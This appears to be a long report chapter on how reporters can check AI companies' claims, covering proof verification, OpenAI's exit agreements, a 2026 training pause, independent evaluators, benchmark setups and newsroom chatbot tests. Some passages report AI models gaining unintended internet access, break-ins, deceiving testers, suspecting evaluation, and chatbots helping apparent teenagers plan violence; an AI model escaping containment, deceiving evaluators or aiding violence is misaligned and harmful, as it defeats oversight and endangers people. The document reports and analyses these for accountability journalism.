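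Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without sleep. Nobody had to read it all, because a program could check the steps, as with the Fermat proof. People still had to make sure that the theorem stated at the top was the real one and look at the list of assumptions, since a proof that simply assumes what it needs will pass the check. Running the files through checkers written by different people guards against a bug in any one of them.

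After several independent public checks, Lean's users certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one day after the release. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also ran computer checks and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they confirmed both the original result and a more general one. His checks also confirmed a second version of the proof, posted on November 25, which, at 76,000 lines, was more than 200 times shorter than the first.

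These people all worked from files that everyone had, without needing an interview, an embargoed briefing or early use of a model. A newspaper that had recently annoyed Anthropic could have called any of them and got the same answer as the company's favourite reporter. The newsletter Understanding AI ran the unhedged headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and the claim was correct.

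This went better than OpenAI's release in October, partly because Alpöge's proof was complete in Lean, while more than half of OpenAI's papers had no Lean code. The problem's fame also helped. Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was open, so nobody had to search old journals to find out whether the result was new. With 372 lesser-known problems, somebody has to do that search for each one. Neither reason had much to do with either company's honesty.

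Readers still had to take the division of credit between Alpöge and Claude partly on trust. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge describes steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His account may well be modest and accurate, but it can't be confirmed from the Lean files.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Claims about how a company treats its staff don't come with proof files, and in the best-known case a reporter did the checking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Those who signed weren't supposed to reveal that the agreement existed.

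That last condition made the story hard to get, because everyone who had signed the terms could lose a large sum of money by talking. At least one person hadn't signed, which helped. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had already said in public that he gave up a great deal of money to leave without making the promise. Piper also obtained the papers.

Before Piper's first story came out, OpenAI hadn't made any public claim about the agreements that a reporter could test. Altman then wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Within days Piper published a second story, based on leaked company documents. They included founding papers, signed by Altman, for the entity that held employees' equity. These papers gave OpenAI wide powers to take that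 equity back. Chief executives do sign things they haven't read, so the signature doesn't prove that Altman's denial was false, but it made the denial much harder to rely on, which no interview with him could have done.

The change came quickly. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise ran both ways, and that it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. It also repeated that it would not cancel vested equity. So this is history and not a description of how OpenAI treats leavers today. But the reporters who came later probably benefited from it. Hao and Farrow both relied heavily on people who had worked at OpenAI, and some of those people would have had far more to lose under the old terms. (Former staff still owe the company confidentiality about its technology,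 so they can't simply hand over its test results.)

OpenAI contributed little beyond a comment, which became evidence only because Piper could compare it with documents. A reporter on good terms with the company might even have had a harder time, because they would probably have asked the press office first, alerting it to the story before the former employees had agreed to talk.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

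The hardest of these claims to check is OpenAI's statement that it stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The claim sounds like an admission, and it comes from OpenAI itself, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, published in August, Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

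OpenAI also described what it changed. Its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. It continually uses its strongest models to look for ways out of their containment, so that engineers can close those gaps. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company has begun writing safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It reviews a model before staff can use it and again before the public can.

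Some of OpenAI's account is easy to believe, because eleven days without training its best models must have cost it a good deal and companies don't usually invent embarrassing accidents. But a pause also makes a company look responsible, and readers have to trust OpenAI's use of the word "limited" for the embarrassing part. The word could mean that the model read a few web pages, or that it could have sent messages to anyone but didn't. Checking the network logs would settle which is true. The Hugging Face break-in in July had an outside victim who could notice it, but outsiders may not notice when a model only reads web pages.

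There is also a dispute about what such incidents mean. According to InternetUA, Gebru and Bender cite security experts who thought the summer's break-ins had more to do with OpenAI's neglect of basic security practice than with models acting on their own. Gebru and Bender present this as a reason to be less impressed by the models. It is a weak reason, because a model that exploits poor security has still broken in. But if the September incident was mostly carelessness, reporters should ask who left the connection open, whether anyone had warned about it after July, and how long the model had access before somebody noticed.

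To check those facts, a reporter would need incident reports, accounts from staff who were there, or an outside examiner whom OpenAI had allowed to look. The 35-second figure would be easier to check, because OpenAI could let an outsider choose when to give the order, give it, and time the result. If OpenAI refused, that would be worth reporting.

### What settled each case

| Case | First public account | Who checked, and with what | Needed from the company | Time | Result |
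|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics, 2026 | OpenAI | Mathematicians reading the papers, and Lean for about 45% of the October ones | Papers and proof files, which it published | One day for the sign error, much longer for the rest | Three of 722 manuscripts withdrawn, 14 revised, a dispute over credit |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Epoch AI from public evidence, and the AI Security Institute with the model | Nothing private for Epoch, use of the model for the institute | About two months for Epoch's review | Jump in exploiting flaws confirmed, gain in finding them unclear |
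| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge, of Anthropic | Lean's community and Rubinstein, by computer | Proof files, which were public | One day | Correct |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Vox | Piper, from documents and former staff | Only a reply | About a week from story to change | Confirmed, and OpenAI dropped the terms |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | An outsider would need logs or witnesses | Almost everything | Open | Rests on OpenAI's account |

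No interview with an executive settled any of these cases. That fits what critics of access journalism say, though the cases are a somewhat unfair test, since interviews are better for learning why people did something than for finding out whether a theorem is true. Altman's reply about the exit agreements was useful because it committed him to a version of events.

The companies' cooperation did matter in the capability cases, but mostly in a form they couldn't use to punish critics. Anthropic and OpenAI put proofs on the internet, where critics could read them too, and the companies couldn't take them back from a mathematician who complained. By contrast, a company chooses who gets early use of a model or a private briefing, and it can cut them off. Of the checks that reached a result, only the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos needed this selective access. So even a reporter who fears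 losing access could safely be as blunt about the 722 manuscripts as Retraction Watch was.

Reporters also did little of the checking themselves. In the cases about mathematics and hacking, they found the right specialists and waited for them to check the claims. Some of the concern about access therefore applies to sources rather than reporters. OpenAI offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best models, and has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results by AI. This support is useful, and many mathematicians have criticised the company anyway. But someone whose research now depends on a free account has a small reason to be polite about the company, and a reporter who quotes them should ask about it, as they would ask a doctor about payments from a drug company.

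Mathematics also makes checking look more effective than it is. Gebru and Bender point out that the field is convenient for tuning models because a computer can tell whether an answer is right. That also makes it convenient for reporters. No proof checker like Lean can verify a claim that a company would stop training if a model became dangerous. The exit agreements became public because many people had received the same document and one of them had refused to sign it, whereas far fewer people would have seen the network logs from September 20.

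## Independent evaluators as a source for reporters

A reporter who can't judge a company's claim can call an independent evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests models or examines the developer's evidence. The AI Security Institute and Epoch AI both evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. But many evaluators also need things from the companies, so a reporter who relies on evaluators may still depend indirectly on access.

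### What evaluators can tell a reporter

Some evaluators score models that anyone can buy. On November 17, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Another new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI would readily have told a reporter about the five-point gain and the lower price, but probably not about the second-place ranking.

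The same post also provided a late check on Anthropic. When Fable 5.2 came out, the only robotics score in Anthropic's table was from a test the company ran itself. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 a score of 75 on its own robotics test, which is still a research preview. Fable 5.2 therefore did fairly well on an outside test too, but OpenAI's two new models scored higher, at 79 and 78.

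Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation also score models, and both build benchmarks. ARC Prize makes puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores only on tasks it keeps fully or partly private.

Other evaluators test models before the public can use them. The AI Security Institute, part of a British government department, says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems since its creation in 2023. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that models can finish on their own. Apollo Research checks whether models deceive their users or testers. In 2025 Apollo found so much deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. The public learned this because Anthropic included it in the system card.

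An auditor examines the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, with access to training processes, governance records and staff. Such an audit would provide the kind of evidence that reporters lacked when OpenAI announced its pause in September, but little of this auditing happens yet. The paper proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest.

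### One model, two scores

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC Prize benchmark, but it also scored 70.3% on the same benchmark. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, and both are correct.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs as well as which levels it completes, so a score of 70.3% doesn't mean that the model finished 70.3% of the games.

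ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, explains how one model can get two such different scores. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second setup, called a provider adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

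| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory affected the score more than reasoning effort did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% without it at the highest. The adapter also cut the cost of a run at the highest setting from about $26,000 to about $17,000.

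OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With the two memory settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI's complaint is reasonable because customers can use those settings, but the company was also asking for a test on which it does better. ARC Prize handled the conflict well by publishing both scores with clear labels, so people can use the results without accepting OpenAI's preferred setup.

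A reporter comparing companies should use the 70.3%, while the 100% is relevant to a story about what the model can do with OpenAI's own tools. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup. A reader who saw only "100%" for OpenAI and "79%" for Anthropic would think OpenAI was far ahead, when Anthropic leads on the setup they share. The standard score also shows progress better, because GPT-6.2 Astra gained 7.6 points on it but could gain only 0.1 with the adapter, where its predecessor had almost reached the maximum.

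Some accounts of the score left out the test setup. OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without mentioning the adapter in that sentence. The headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), from Brazil's TecStudio, gives the 100% score and mentions faults reported by users, but also omits the setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the role of the harness, the software part of the setup. The harness only let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the model still had to solve the puzzles.

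Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, fit both results into one headline by adding that the model scored almost perfectly with an adapter. A similar headline for November would be "GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70% on puzzle test, 100% with OpenAI's memory tools". The story should also mention ARC Prize's view that even a perfect score doesn't prove a model has general intelligence as flexible as a person's.

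Few newsrooms could have produced these numbers themselves. ARC Prize's listed prices for GPT-6 Astra, at six effort levels on each of the two setups, total about $358,000.

### Which test conditions a story must carry

In December the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its report on testing the two models against a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Each model started from a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. The model had to break in far enough to recover the scrambled form of the research division's administrator password.

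Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on an easier network.

The headline of Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, used the same striking figure as Constantin. That figure came from the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. "In a median of 15 hours" would have been more representative and still quite alarming.

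The conditions of the test matter more than the time. Zorz (2026) lists them in full in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and some change what a reader should conclude.

| Condition | Why it matters | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | The public version may refuse or block the same requests | Opening |
| No security staff were watching | A real company would have had hours to notice the attack | Opening |
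| A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network | They could skip the step of breaking into the outer machines | Opening |
| One Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security fixes | Some methods might fail on an up-to-date system | Later in the story |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Most companies' networks are very different | Later in the story |

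The opening of Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the success rate, the fastest time and the three most important conditions. It then explains that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. It's a little longer than most news openings, but a reader who stops there has a fair idea of what happened.

A story can also mislead by listing only the conditions that make the result less impressive. Zorz reports that better software around the model, a larger budget or human help could each have improved its performance. Zero Energy may also have been harder to break into than a real network because it lacked clutter such as forgotten old machines. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start from the router and still failed, so the error alone can't explain the newer models' success.

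*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from another evaluator, the security company Irregular, reports tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so reporters shouldn't rely much on the difficulty labels. A model can take over the same simulated network every time and still fail at the most difficult work, so a reporter would get a better story by calling both evaluators than by calling only one.

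### What evaluators need from the companies

To run the Zero Energy test, the AI Security Institute needed OpenAI to give it an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which no reporter could have bought. Constantin writes that the institute tested the model from November 10 to 13, a few days before its release. The results came out on December 1, about two weeks after the launch stories.

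Marcus complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that "enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not", and called this good marketing. Enthusiasts can still find faults. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers of the next version complained that the model got into unproductive loops, gave confusing answers and stopped tasks before finishing them. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements.

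That reply may be true, but a company can use it against almost any early criticism, and it applies equally to early praise. Anyone quoting a pre-release test should find out which version the evaluator used and whether anyone has repeated the test on the released version.

Short deadlines limit what evaluators can find. METR wrote in 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, using only simple software around the model. With more time, it might have gotten o3 to perform better, so its result was closer to a minimum than a full measure of the model's ability.

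Contracts can restrict what evaluators publish. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Companies can legitimately check for trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. But approval rights also let them ask for gentler wording, and readers see only the final version. Brundage and colleagues write that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information.

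Evaluators without a contract face another risk. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that people who probe models may lose access to them or receive legal threats. Reporters fear similar treatment, but an evaluator may have more to lose, because one that can't test OpenAI's models can't do a large part of its job. An evaluator also has less freedom than a reporter to soften a result. If it has used the same benchmark on ten models, it can't easily make the eleventh look better, though it could still choose a more favorable test or leave a worrying result for a later report.

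Independent evaluators can also have financial ties to the developers whose models they test. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credits.

| Evaluator | Main sources of money | What it usually needs from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Sales of data and private testing, including to AI companies | The public product, and sometimes early use |
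| Epoch AI | Grants and paid projects, including work for OpenAI | The public product |
| ARC Prize | Donations | Terms of use that keep its tasks private |
| AI Security Institute | The British government | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards |
| METR | Donations | Early versions, and internal information for some reports |
| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial work | Early versions |

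Publicly funded evaluators can still have conflicts of interest. In 2025 the department that runs Britain's AI Security Institute signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, partly to encourage investment in the country. Private donors can also bring a bias, since many of the people who fund and staff AI evaluation took it up because they worry about the technology. That could make them quicker to publish an alarming result than a reassuring one.

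### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's independence concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so the answers weren't on the internet, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed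 verbally not to train its models on the problems.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. But a company can benefit from having the answers without training on them, for example by testing several versions of a model and keeping the best one. Reporters who described o3's score in December as a result on an independent, secret test were missing a fact their readers needed.

Epoch then disclosed OpenAI's role and arranged to withhold some of the solutions from the company. It also ran its own tests, and in April 2025 it found that the released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's 25% figure was false, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power, the released model differed from the one it had tested in December, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Still, the 10% figure was a better guide to what customers were getting, and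 it came four months after OpenAI's.

When Epoch added a harder fourth tier in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 questions and that Epoch had kept back the other 20. This disclosure helps reporters judge later claims. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on this tier. If the score covers all 48 questions, the model got only one wrong. Assuming the division hadn't changed, it must have solved at least 19 of the 20 that Epoch kept back, and access to the other 28 answers couldn't explain that. If the score had been 50%, a reporter would have needed to ask for separate results on the two groups to rule out that explanation.

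### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. A bank that disliked the rating it expected from Moody's could go to Standard & Poor's. Investors and many of the reporters covering these products relied on the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

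That figure doesn't show that payment caused the mistakes, because the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) has better evidence from the 1970s. For a few years Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. When Standard & Poor's started charging issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

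AI evaluation has some of the same features. There are only a few frontier companies, so losing one as a customer would hurt an evaluator, and a company can choose the evaluator whose methods suit it. In the case of FrontierMath, a company paid for a test and later reported its own score on it.

Developers don't pay evaluators to produce most published scores of AI models. Anyone with enough money can test a released model without the developer's permission. If Artificial Analysis gave a poor model a high score, Epoch AI and thousands of customers could contradict it within days, whereas investors had to wait years to find out that a mortgage security was bad.

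The comparison fits audits of company practices much better. The company would probably choose and pay the auditor, the evidence would be confidential, and nobody else could repeat the work. Government demand for audits could add to the danger. Before 2008, American financial rules encouraged many investors to hold highly rated securities, which made a good rating valuable even to people who doubted it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems. That would give companies a strong reason to get audited, but also a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

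### How to make auditors more independent

To prevent this, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait for a period before moving between an AI company and an auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that has overseen company auditors since the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

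The authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI. Their experience is useful, but a reporter who quotes them in favour of mandatory audits should mention that their organisations might get some of the auditing work.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that, before a review inside the company begins, the developer and the evaluators agree which systems, documents and staff the evaluators can see. This would make it harder for the developer to withdraw access after the evaluators found something worrying. The paper also warns that an assessment loses independence if the developer has too much control over the evaluators' notes. With such an agreement, an outsider could have read the network logs from OpenAI's September incident and judged whether the model's internet access was really "limited".

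Cost is a serious objection to independent evaluations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes them as costly, technically complex and often dependent on privileged access. If each company pays its own auditor, the auditor has an incentive to give good results to win the next contract, as credit rating agencies had with the issuers that paid them. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, with an outside body assigning the auditors. That would weaken the incentive, but someone would still have to set the fees, and smaller developers might struggle to pay them.

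Companies are also entitled to keep some secrets. Brundage and colleagues would let them publish a shortened report while their boards, and sometimes regulators, receive the full one. Reporters would then have to trust the summary. It would help if the auditor controlled the wording and had to say what kinds of material it had left out.

Security is harder to dismiss as an excuse. Everyone who can examine a model's internals is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Auditors could work on the company's premises, and the company could log every file they open. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that it remains unclear how to give assessors meaningful access while preventing theft or misuse. For the same reason, the two highest levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose may take a long time to reach. They say neither is technically or organisationally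 feasible yet.

An easier reform would be a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. It would help evaluators who have no contract with the company and so don't need its approval to publish. Because a criminal could pose as a researcher, Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established practices.

Reporters can already ask an evaluator who paid for the work, who chose the test, how long the evaluator had, and whether the developer could have changed or stopped the report. They should also ask when the work was done, because Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems.

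### How far evaluators can replace executives

Evaluators can almost completely replace executives as sources for claims about a released model's capabilities. A reporter could have learned GPT-6.2 Astra's rank, its cost, both ARC-AGI-3 scores and its results on Zero Energy without speaking to anyone at OpenAI. An interview with Altman would have added little, and he would have had an obvious reason to prefer the 100% figure. The reporter would have had to wait for some of the results, which came out two weeks after the launch. The company still decides whether any evaluator gets access to an unreleased model.

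Evaluators help less with safety claims. They can show that a model can break into a network, or that it deceived people during a test. It is much harder for them to show that a model is safe, because it may behave differently outside the test. Anthropic has admitted that Fable 5.2 more often suspects it is being evaluated, which makes this problem worse.

Most evaluators also can't tell a reporter whether a company shortened a test to meet a launch date or ignored an employee's warning. An executive could, but has strong reasons not to. Asking executives is still worthwhile, as Altman's reply about the exit agreements showed. Until auditors can read internal records and interview staff, reporters will usually have to learn what happened from the people who were there or the documents they wrote.

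## Technical reporting desks and the records they need

A technical reporting desk is a newsroom team that can run its own tests, analyse data and read technical papers. It could be as small as a reporter, a data journalist who writes code, and an editor who knows enough statistics to catch bad comparisons. The desk tests products that anyone can buy, and compares each new system card with the last one and with what the company has promised since. For biology or hacking, it needs specialists who have agreed to be available on launch day and have disclosed to it any money or free models they get from AI companies.

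Newsrooms did this kind of reporting on other subjects before AI. The Markup, an American nonprofit newsroom founded by the journalists Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson, started publishing in 2020 with the help of $20 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. In 2021 it analysed more than two million mortgage applications. After adjusting for 17 factors, it found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. Lenders' trade groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores. The objection was fair, but The Markup couldn't have included the scores because the government collects them and keeps them out of the public data.

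The Markup could investigate lending without any lender's help because a 1975 law requires lenders to report the loan applications they receive, and the government publishes most of the details. For a 2022 investigation, its reporters collected the data themselves by opening hospital websites and recording what their own browsers sent out. They found that 33 of *Newsweek*'s top 100 American hospitals were sending information to Facebook when someone tried to book an appointment.

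In March 2024, The Markup tested a chatbot that New York City had set up to advise businesses. The chatbot told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, both of which are illegal. The city added warnings but left the chatbot running. Nearly two years later, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down. The Markup joined CalMatters, a larger nonprofit newsroom, in 2024, so even very generous initial funding may not be enough for such a newsroom to survive on its own.

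### What newsrooms found when they tested chatbots

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much bigger test. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, came from real audience searches. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports that 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written which, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

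That figure went into the headline of EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Most of the problems were with sourcing, such as a missing link or a link to a page that didn't support the claim, although a reader could easily take the figure to mean that assistants get the news wrong almost half the time. More than half of the sourcing problems came from Gemini, which had serious ones in 72% of its answers. Without Gemini, the share of answers with serious sourcing problems falls from 31% to 18%.

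More surprisingly, the appendix shows that the journalists rated Gemini best on factual accuracy, with significant inaccuracies in 14% of its answers against 20% for ChatGPT, although it was the worst at reproducing quotations. A missing source is a fault in a news answer, but someone deciding whether to believe Gemini would want to know its 14% figure for inaccuracies as well as its 72% figure for sourcing.

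The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, since they lose visitors when people get their news from an assistant. The EBU used the findings to press regulators to act. But coordinators guarded against exaggeration by rechecking every rating of "significant" before it counted. The questions were also unrepresentative, because each began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few users would do.

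The results went out of date quickly. The broadcasters collected their answers in May and June and published in late October, by which time OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free ChatGPT. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the test, although newer evidence was available. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions based on that day's BBC stories to six chatbots over two weeks in February. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes large regional differences and poor chatbot performance on imperfect prompts.

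NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a smaller test that turned out well for the companies. It was done with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and the researchers wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral and the other assumed that the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

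NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which makes the result much more useful. Chatbots left a false story wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search links did, while the AI summaries above those links did so more often than the links. Without the comparison, a reporter could have written an alarming story about the quarter of chatbot answers that fell short, and readers wouldn't have known that a normal search was worse.

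CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested something closer to a safety claim. In late 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning violence and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time and discouraged the user in 12% of cases. Claude accounts for most of that 12%, having discouraged the user 76% of the time. If all ten chatbots counted equally, the other nine averaged about 5%.

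Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour but still eyebrow-raising, which seems about right. Some of what counted as help was information a map or search engine would also provide, so the test is poor evidence of how much danger the chatbots added. It is much better evidence that most of them didn't react when an apparent child talked about violence, though their makers would presumably want them to.

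### What a small test can support

A newsroom can estimate how far luck might have moved a score with

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the share of answers that passed and *n* is the number of answers. For one chatbot that passes 75% of NPR's 30 questions, this comes to about 8 percentage points. Two such chatbots would have to differ by roughly 22 points before a reporter could say with much confidence that one was better, and the true margin is wider because the questions came in pairs about the same story. A test of this size can support a statement about chatbots in general but not a league table. The BBC and EBU had about 675 answers from each assistant, which brings the error down to about 2 points.

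Big tests are expensive mainly because people have to read the answers. If each review took 20 minutes, the 2,709 answers would have taken one person about 900 hours, or half a working year. At the same pace, NPR's 180 chatbot answers would have taken 60 hours. A local paper could manage a test of that size once or twice a year, though probably not in the week a model launches.

The companies responded to this testing, but it is hard to tell how much they improved. Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the issue, and Google and OpenAI said they had released new models since the test. Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries NPR had shared with the company, but this may have fixed only those queries. Google said some of its answers had also changed, but objected that the questions were rare and didn't represent normal use. A desk can check most of these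 replies by withholding half its questions from the companies and running them again a few months later.

None of these newsrooms tested the claims a company made when it launched a new model. Nobody seems to have measured whether outlets with a technical desk report such claims more accurately than outlets without one.

### A procedure for launch day

In the earlier example, where the embargo runs from Friday until noon on Monday, a three-person desk could handle the launch as follows.

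| When | What the desk does |
|---|---|
| Before any briefing | Keeps the company's safety framework, last system card and dated promises in one file, and runs 100 unpublished tasks on the current model |
| Friday | Agrees the terms of the embargo and sends written questions |
| Weekend | Lists every claim and marks it as checkable now, checkable after release, or checkable only with company records |
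| Monday, noon | Publishes a short story that attributes unchecked claims and mentions the embargo |
| Monday afternoon and Tuesday | Runs the 100 tasks on the new model and looks for corrections to the system card |
| A week later | Adds results from outside evaluators to the top of the original story |
| Three months later | Goes back to the promises and to the claims nobody had checked |

The terms matter most. The desk should agree to a release time and very little else. It shouldn't let the company approve the text or choose whom the desk calls after noon on Monday. It should ask to show the documents to two named specialists who accept the same release time, since otherwise three journalists will spend the weekend guessing at what a 200-page card means. If the company refuses, the desk can still take the briefing and tell readers that no outsider had seen the evidence.

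The written questions should cover what the card is likely to leave vague. Which version did the company test, and with what setup? How long did outside testers have, and could the company change their reports? Did the company shorten or drop any planned safety tests? A press officer may not answer the last question, but a written refusal is useful if a former employee later describes the dropped test.

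Under this procedure, the desk would have labeled Claude Fable 5.2's robotics score as Anthropic's own claim and kept it out of Monday's headline. Eight days later, the desk could have added the result of Artificial Analysis' robotics test. Most readers would have seen only the first version, so that version has to attribute the claim correctly.

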